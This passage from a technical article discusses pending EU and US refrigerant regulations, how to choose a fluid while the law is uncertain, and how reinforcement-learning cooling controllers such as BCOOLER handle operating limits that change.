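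Estimates of the law's date differ widely. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) gives early 2027, which fits the Commission's draft better than a finished law. National Law Review's *Second Public Consultation on PFAS EU Restriction Just Started* (2026) puts publication in 2029 or 2030. Most of the draft exemptions last 13.5 years from publication, so they would end between 2042 and 2044 on the later estimate.

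The regulation of refrigerants is still in dispute. Climate Control News' *Chemours calls for F-Gas extension* (2026) reports that the chemical manufacturer Chemours backs carmakers who want a longer transition for vehicle air conditioning. The chemical industry also complains that a PFAS ban would regulate refrigerants twice. Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *DUH entlarvt Falschaussagen der Chemieindustrie zur Beschränkung von PFAS*, a press release from a campaign group, replies that 40,000 tonnes of refrigerants a year are so far unregulated.

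The United States has loosened some of its limits. A 2023 rule capped GWP at 150 or 300 for new supermarket refrigeration systems, depending on their size and type. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), the final rule published on 26 May, revised the 2023 rule. According to National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026), supermarket systems will have an interim limit of 1,400 from January 2027 until the old limits return in January 2032. Cold stores also have until 2032 to meet their original limits, according to Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Changes To "Technology Transitions" Provisions Of The AIM Act* (2026).

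In its fact sheet *Final Rule* (2026), EPA calls the earlier deadlines burdensome and unrealistic. It expects the rule and a related proposal on leak repairs to save over $2.4 billion together.

A supermarket designer should now search again, because the change readmits fluids such as R-32 and many nonflammable blends. She needs to use the statutory GWP values. McLinden and colleagues list R-134a with a GWP of 1,300, which would fall under the new limit, but the American statute assigns it 1,430, which exceeds it.

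She also needs a new price forecast. The 2020 law that lets EPA set these limits also requires the country to cut HFC consumption by 85% by 2036, and *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a legal challenge to it failed in June. More new equipment will therefore need refrigerant from a shrinking supply. In a statement published by HARDI (2026), a distributors' association that is challenging parts of the new rule in court, an allied contractors' group cites EPA's forecast that refrigerant prices will rise by 12–24% by 2029. The relaxation enlarges the feasible set but makes some of the readmitted fluids more expensive to use.

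The old limits could also return early, because Massachusetts, 17 other states, the District of Columbia and New York City have asked a federal court to review the rule.

### Choosing a fluid before the law is settled

Suppose a fluorinated fluid saves a manufacturer 10 per unit now, compared with the best unfluorinated alternative, but costs 40 to replace if a law bans it. If the chance of a ban is $p$, the average gain is

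$$10 - 40p$$

which is positive only if $p$ is below 25%.

The choice depends on the chance that a ban forces a replacement during the equipment's life. An engineer might estimate an 80% chance that the EU adopts the restriction and, if it does, a 30% chance that her product doesn't get a long enough exemption. Multiplying them gives 24%, which makes the fluid narrowly worthwhile financially. If the second figure were 35%, the result would be 28% and the fluid would no longer be worthwhile. In this case she would learn more from studying the exemptions than from refining her estimate of whether the law will pass.

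An average also does not reflect that one ban would affect every unit at once, so a company that sold a million units could not offset the loss against units that escaped the ban. The company may prefer to limit its regret, the difference between what its choice earns and what the best choice would have earned under the rule that takes effect. The table adds a third option, equipment that starts with the fluorinated fluid but can accept the alternative later. It costs 3 more to build and 12 to convert.

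| Choice | Gain without a ban | Gain with a ban | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorinated fluid | 10 | −30 | 30 |
| Alternative fluid | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Convertible equipment | 7 | −5 | 5 |

The convertible equipment has the smallest possible regret. It also has the highest average gain whenever the chance of a ban is between about 11% and 58%, so the manufacturer doesn't need a precise estimate of that chance. Building it for so little extra money would be difficult. In the NIST simulations, propane has about 38% more capacity than R-1234yf, so a compressor sized for one would not suit the other. Propane also needs stricter fire precautions.

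Companies can also regret preparing for a strict law. *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) reports a backlash from US manufacturers against the delay for grocery refrigeration. HARDI complains that EPA ignored over a decade of work to prepare for the change. A company that redesigned its products early must now compete for another five years with rivals that did not.

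When there are only a few possible rules and each is specific, the engineer can run the search under each one. This table shows the results for the 27 NIST fluids. Its third column leaves out ammonia, which is toxic, and the three fluids that the researchers did not simulate.

| Rule | Fluids left | Most efficient | Described as nonflammable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP up to 1,400 | 27 | R-32 | Carbon dioxide, R-134, R-1225ye(Z) |
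| GWP up to 750 | 26 | R-32 | Carbon dioxide, R-1225ye(Z) |
| GWP up to 150 | 24 | Propene | Carbon dioxide, R-1225ye(Z) |
| GWP up to 150, no PFAS | 17 | Propene | Carbon dioxide |

Propene is legal in every row and at most 0.5% less efficient than the best fluid, so a manufacturer that can handle its flammability has little reason to wait for the law to settle. The outcome matters much more to a manufacturer that needs a nonflammable fluid, because if the PFAS ban passes along with a strict GWP limit, its only option would be carbon dioxide, which requires extensively redesigned equipment.

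Keeping the rejected candidates makes such comparisons fast if the record lists every reason for each rejection. A chain of filters normally records only the first test that a molecule fails. R-1225ye(Z) has too little capacity and is also toxic under long exposure. If the record listed only capacity, an engineer designing a large machine, where capacity matters less, might bring the fluid back without knowing about its toxicity. Running all the quick tests on every molecule partly solves this. Toxicity research is too slow to do for every molecule, so the record should mark toxicity as unchecked where it has not been studied.

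The record should also keep each molecule's structure. The NIST list dates from 2017, six years before the EU proposal, but its structures are enough to apply the PFAS definition. The antenna engineers' first scores were not enough to judge designs for the new orbit, because they did not include the overhead gain it required.

### The wording of a rule and its purpose

A substitute can satisfy every word of a rule and still cause harm of another kind. The formula for warming shows how this happened with HFOs:

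$$\text{AGWP} = \text{RE} \times \tau \times \big(1 - e^{-100/\tau}\big)$$

AGWP is the total warming effect of a kilogram of gas over 100 years, and dividing it by the figure for carbon dioxide gives the GWP. RE is how strongly the gas traps heat, and $\tau$ is how many years it lasts in the air. Shortening the lifetime from 10 years to 10 days without changing RE reduces the GWP by a factor of about 365. HFOs have a double bond that reacts quickly in air, so their lifetimes are short and their GWPs very low.

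The GWP formula leaves out the gas's breakdown products. R-1234yf breaks down within weeks, mostly into trifluoroacetic acid, which keeps the $\text{CF}_3$ group and hardly degrades. A search that minimises GWP therefore favours molecules that break down quickly, even if the products last for centuries. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives a reason to expect problems when an objective omits an attribute such as persistence, though persistence won't necessarily get worse in every case.

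Regulators have tried to anticipate the next substitution. Mondaq's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026) explains that EU restrictions usually cover particular substances, but the PFAS proposal covers the whole class, partly to stop companies from switching to a close relative of a banned chemical. The proposal also excludes fully degradable subgroups, which brings its wording closer to its purpose, since persistence is the main concern.

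A definition based on structure can still classify very similar molecules differently. R-134 and R-134a each have two carbon, two hydrogen and four fluorine atoms. R-134a is a PFAS because three of its fluorine atoms are on one carbon, while R-134 has two on each and is not. This distinction seems sensible, because R-134 has no $\text{CF}_3$ group to leave behind. But R-134 has a GWP of 1,120, so a designer who considered only the PFAS rule could solve the persistence problem with a refrigerant that reintroduces the warming problem.

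R-1123 is a more attractive way to avoid the rule. Two of its fluorine atoms are on a carbon with a double bond, which the definition does not cover. Its GWP is 3, and it has slightly more capacity than R-410A. However, *Tradeoffs and Compatibilities* reports that the pure fluid can react with itself under certain conditions, producing carbon, carbon tetrafluoride and hydrogen fluoride, which is highly toxic. McLinden and colleagues found published information only on short exposure to R-1123, so they did not know its effects over years of use.

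An engineer can encode the wording of a rule as a constraint and add a separate estimate of the harm the rule is meant to prevent. For refrigerants, a program could predict each candidate's breakdown products and penalise the candidate if they persist, whether or not the definition covers them. This penalty would have counted against R-1234yf before anyone proposed the PFAS ban. It would not have helped around 1930, when nobody knew that chlorine from a refrigerant could reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone.

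## Cooling plants run by learned controllers whose limits change

When a refrigerant rule changes, a chemist can filter the same list of molecules again. A cooling plant is harder to revise if its controller was trained by reinforcement learning. The controller's policy, usually a neural network, turns sensor readings into equipment settings. Training under the old limits shaped the whole network, so it has no single number that someone could edit to change a limit, as they could with the target on an ordinary thermostat.

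### Where the limit enters training

Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ that earns the most reward while keeping a cost below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

$J_r$ is the expected total reward and $J_c$ the expected total cost. For a cooling plant, the reward could be the negative of the energy used, and the cost could be the degree-hours by which the building is too warm. Because $J_c$ is an average, a policy can meet the limit overall and still exceed it on some days.

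A common approach turns the limit into a price $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The limit affects only the price, and the policy responds only to the price. The method relies on a condition called zero duality gap, which *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes. It means that pricing the cost correctly gives as good a result as imposing the limit directly.

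Suppose a policy that leaves a building too warm by $c$ degree-hours a day uses $(10-c)^2$ units of energy above the minimum. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per degree-hour, the best policy has $c = 10 - \lambda/2$. Let the limit be 4 degree-hours, the starting penalty zero and the step size $\eta = 1$. The first policy has $c = 10$, which is 6 over the limit, so the penalty rises to 6. The next policy has $c = 7$, which is 3 over, so the penalty rises to 9. Training settles at $c = 4$ and a penalty of 12, which is the limit's shadow price.

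If a new rule lowers the limit to 2, the policy in the plant continues to produce $c = 4$. Changing $d$ or $\lambda$ in the training program has no effect until somebody retrains the policy. If training resumes from the old policy (a warm start), $c$ falls from 4 to 3, then to 2.5, and approaches 2. A controller that learns on the real plant would therefore break a tighter rule until it had almost finished learning. If the rule became looser, the controller would comply throughout but waste energy while it learned.

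### Trials at a university and a mixed-use building

Google began with its own data centres, using AI from its laboratory DeepMind, as Evans and Gao (2016) reported in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count that work as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was. The survey does count two later trials, which Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe in detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*.

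DeepMind and Google ran the trials with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In both plants, chillers cooled the water that circulated through the buildings, and cooling towers released the heat outside. Hand-written rules had previously determined the settings.

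The learned controller, BCOOLER, chose 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures and the number of towers to run:

1. The program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met every limit on the settings themselves.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy each combination would use over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each limited sensor reading would reach.
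3. The program discarded every combination that the networks predicted would break a limit on those readings.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty where the networks disagreed. In 5% of decisions it tried a promising but less certain one.

Each trial lasted three months. The old rules and BCOOLER ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and excluded the first two hours after each handover. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building.

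Engineers had improved the old rules before the trials, so an average plant might save more. But both trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons. BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high, because the equipment was already running near its maximum. A plant in a hot climate might therefore save less over a whole year.

The survey describes the trials as two field experiments, not a broad rollout. According to *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), later work by Zhan and colleagues in 2025 reduced energy use by 14–21% with a controller trained on recorded data. *Smarter Buildings, Smarter Savings*, by Volent and Vangilder, reviews recent pilots and industry deployments of AI in commercial buildings. But *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments of learned cooling control has not kept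 pace with the algorithms.

### How the operators' limits changed

BCOOLER had to stay within 59 limits on its settings and 24 on sensor readings. The facility managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a rule, but they had never needed to list every rule in a form that a program could use. Luo and colleagues also found it very hard to get the managers to say how large a penalty a violation deserved, which an engineer would need to know to set the penalty weight $\lambda$ by hand.

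The engineers discovered several problems only after they had written the limits down:

- Some limits conflicted, so no combination of settings was acceptable.
- Some prevented BCOOLER from choosing settings that the old rules used regularly.
- Some were so tight that both controllers broke them.
- Some used different units from the sensors they referred to.

The engineers worked with Trane to correct these faults, often by relaxing a limit. The managers had stated some requirements more strictly than they applied them, whereas most of the engineering design cases involve a requirement that nobody stated.

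Comparing BCOOLER with the old rules is a good way to find limits that are too strict, but it can easily miss limits that nobody has listed. People had to notice those themselves. Either company could switch BCOOLER off and return to the old rules if its recommendations made them uncomfortable. Control also returned to the old rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much or found no acceptable settings. A Trane operator had to switch BCOOLER on again by hand.

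The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the method could not handle the requirement that chillers turn on and off no more than once every two hours. The engineers wrote separate rules for the number of chillers and left the other settings to the networks.

### Retraining under a new limit

A controller trained with a multiplier on recorded data needs a new training run for each new limit. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that such methods need a fixed limit throughout training, because a moving limit can make the multiplier unstable.

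Li and colleagues simulated a data centre for 40 days, changing the temperature limit on day 14 and the number of servers on day 28. A controller that retrained after each change took 10 days to do so, and its violations reached 4 °C because the old policy ran the plant during retraining. Their system, which generates a policy directly from the new limit, kept violations below 0.1 °C.

An operator with an accurate simulator could avoid the ten days by retraining before the new limit took effect, especially if the limit came from a law with a notice period. The same researchers trained policies for eight sets of conditions in a simulator in about eight minutes. Luo and colleagues had no such simulator for their chiller plants.

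A policy that meets a limit in training may still break it afterwards. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites learned diabetes controllers that broke safety limits on simulated patients not seen in training. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes introducing a new controller in stages. The controller would go through tests on a small physical system, then run in "shadow mode", where operators record its decisions without carrying them out, and then control a non-critical part of the plant. Shadow mode can reveal a strange decision, but not how the plant would have responded to it.

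### Giving the controller the limit as an input

A constraint-conditioned policy receives the limit along with the sensor readings, so an operator can change the limit as they would a thermostat's target. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that collects data under a few limits and learns how the value of each action varies with the limit. For each limit, the method calculates a suitable penalty weight $\lambda$ and the resulting action probabilities. It then trains a single policy to reproduce all of them.

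The bound on the prediction error applies only between the lowest and highest training limits. In the earlier example, a controller trained at limits of 2, 4 and 6 degree-hours could reasonably run at 3, but the bound does not cover a limit of 1.

Other methods, including the constrained decision transformer (CDT), take a target reward as well as a cost limit. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAS* that a user may set a target and a limit that cannot both be met. In the example, a limit of 2 requires at least 64 units of extra energy. If the user asks for 36, CDT has no way to put the limit first. GAS uses recorded data to estimate how much reward is possible within the limit. It controlled costs better than existing methods at tight limits and earned 6% more reward at loose ones. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for excess cost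 and adjusts its size automatically during training.

How the limit enters the network also affects the temperature error. Li and colleagues compared an ordinary conditioned policy with a hypernetwork, which calculates the weights of another network. Under conditions that were within the training range but not used in training, the average temperature error was 1.22 °C for the ordinary policy and 0.31 °C for the hypernetwork. They acknowledge that neither their simulations nor their training method can guarantee that a real plant will stay within its limits.

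### Checking each action against the current limit

BCOOLER's networks predict sensor readings, and the program compares those predictions with limits stored in a separate configuration. It keeps a combination of settings if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction of the ten networks, $\sigma$ measures their disagreement, $\alpha$ was set to 1 and $u$ is an upper limit. Suppose they predict a peak water temperature of 44.4 °F with a $\sigma$ of 0.3. The total, 44.7, is acceptable under a limit of 45. If an operator lowers the limit to 44, the program rejects those settings at its next decision, without any retraining.

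The predictions still depend on data collected under the old limits. When a limit is loosened, that data may include few or no examples of the newly permitted settings. The networks' predictions are then likely to differ more from one another, and the check may reject settings that would be safe.

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar check to a limit on total cost. Its method, CAPS, trains one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost. At each step, CAPS adds the cost so far to the lowest expected cost after each policy's proposed action, then takes the most rewarding action whose total is within the limit.

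Suppose the limit is 20 and the cost so far is 12. A fast action would add at least 10 and a cautious one 5, so CAPS takes the cautious one. If the limit then fell to 10, no action could comply, and CAPS would choose the action with the lowest expected cost. BCOOLER returns control to the old rules in such cases.

The researchers tested CAPS and CDT at six pairs of limits on 38 simulated robot and driving tasks, without retraining either. The higher limit in each pair applies to the harder robot tasks. IQL and SAC+BC are two learning algorithms used inside CAPS. The table gives the share of tasks on which each method's average cost exceeded the limit.

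| Limits | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 53% | 61% | 71% |
| 10 and 20 | 26% | 37% | 58% |
| 15 and 30 | 18% | 24% | 50% |
| 20 and 40 | 13% | 16% | 47% |
| 30 and 60 | 13% | 11% | 42% |
| 40 and 80 | 13% | 8% | 34% |

All three methods broke the tightest limits on more than half the tasks. Chemingui and colleagues note that the benchmark's designers intended it for higher limits. CAPS was safer than CDT at every limit but sometimes earned much less reward. On the harder robot tasks, CAPS with IQL averaged 0.36 on a standard scale, while CDT averaged 0.54.

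CPQ, which trains a separate policy for each limit, kept its average cost within the limits on only 20 of the 38 tasks. On all nine driving tasks it stayed within them but earned a negative reward. Conditioned policies can do much better than CDT. The method in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which adjusts the target reward given to a single policy, was the only one tested that met a limit of 20 on every task.

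The theoretical guarantee for CAPS assumes perfect cost predictions and adds an allowance for chance events at every step. If chance can change the lowest achievable future cost by 0.01 per step, the guarantee allows an extra cost of 10 over 1,000 steps, or half of a limit of 20. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses learned predictions to choose the most rewarding action within the current limit. The shielding paper adds a similar check to a trained policy by making actions less likely when they would use too much of the remaining cost allowance.

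### A noise rule for a plant without a microphone

Suppose a city limits the noise from cooling plants at night. BCOOLER saved energy partly by making the cooling towers work harder so that the chillers could work less. This probably made the fans louder, although Luo and colleagues do not report noise. If the plant has no microphone, the controller has no data on how its settings affect the noise.

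Retraining would not help. Without noise measurements, the training program has nothing to compare with the limit, so it has no basis for raising the penalty weight $\lambda$.

Adding the noise limit as an input would not help either, because the network has never learned how that number should affect its actions. *SaFormer* (2023) explains that conditioned policies need examples with different costs. If no example contains a cost, the method may only imitate the recorded behaviour. Li and colleagues' hypernetwork likewise handles only changes that can be expressed as adjustments to quantities already built into its training.

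A check on predicted noise would also need measurements, unlike a check on the settings. An engineer could measure the towers' noise once with a handheld meter and limit how they run at night, and BCOOLER's program can enforce such a limit immediately.

The engineer must choose that limit carefully. If she allows only two towers instead of three, each fan may have to run 1.5 times as fast to move the same air. By a common rule of thumb, a fan's noise rises by $50\log_{10}$ of the speed ratio, or 8.8 decibels here. Switching off one of three equally loud towers lowers the noise by only 1.8 decibels, so the plant would end up about 7 decibels louder. She would also need to stop the controller from setting very low water temperatures for the towers at night, which would reduce the energy saving.

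With a microphone, the plant could collect about 10,000 measurements in a month, and the engineer could train the networks to predict noise as well. But Luo and colleagues found that networks trained on data from the old control rules often ignored the settings, because those rules rarely varied them. The engineer would therefore have to vary how the towers run. She could do this during the day, when the noise rule does not apply, though traffic would make the fans' noise harder to measure.
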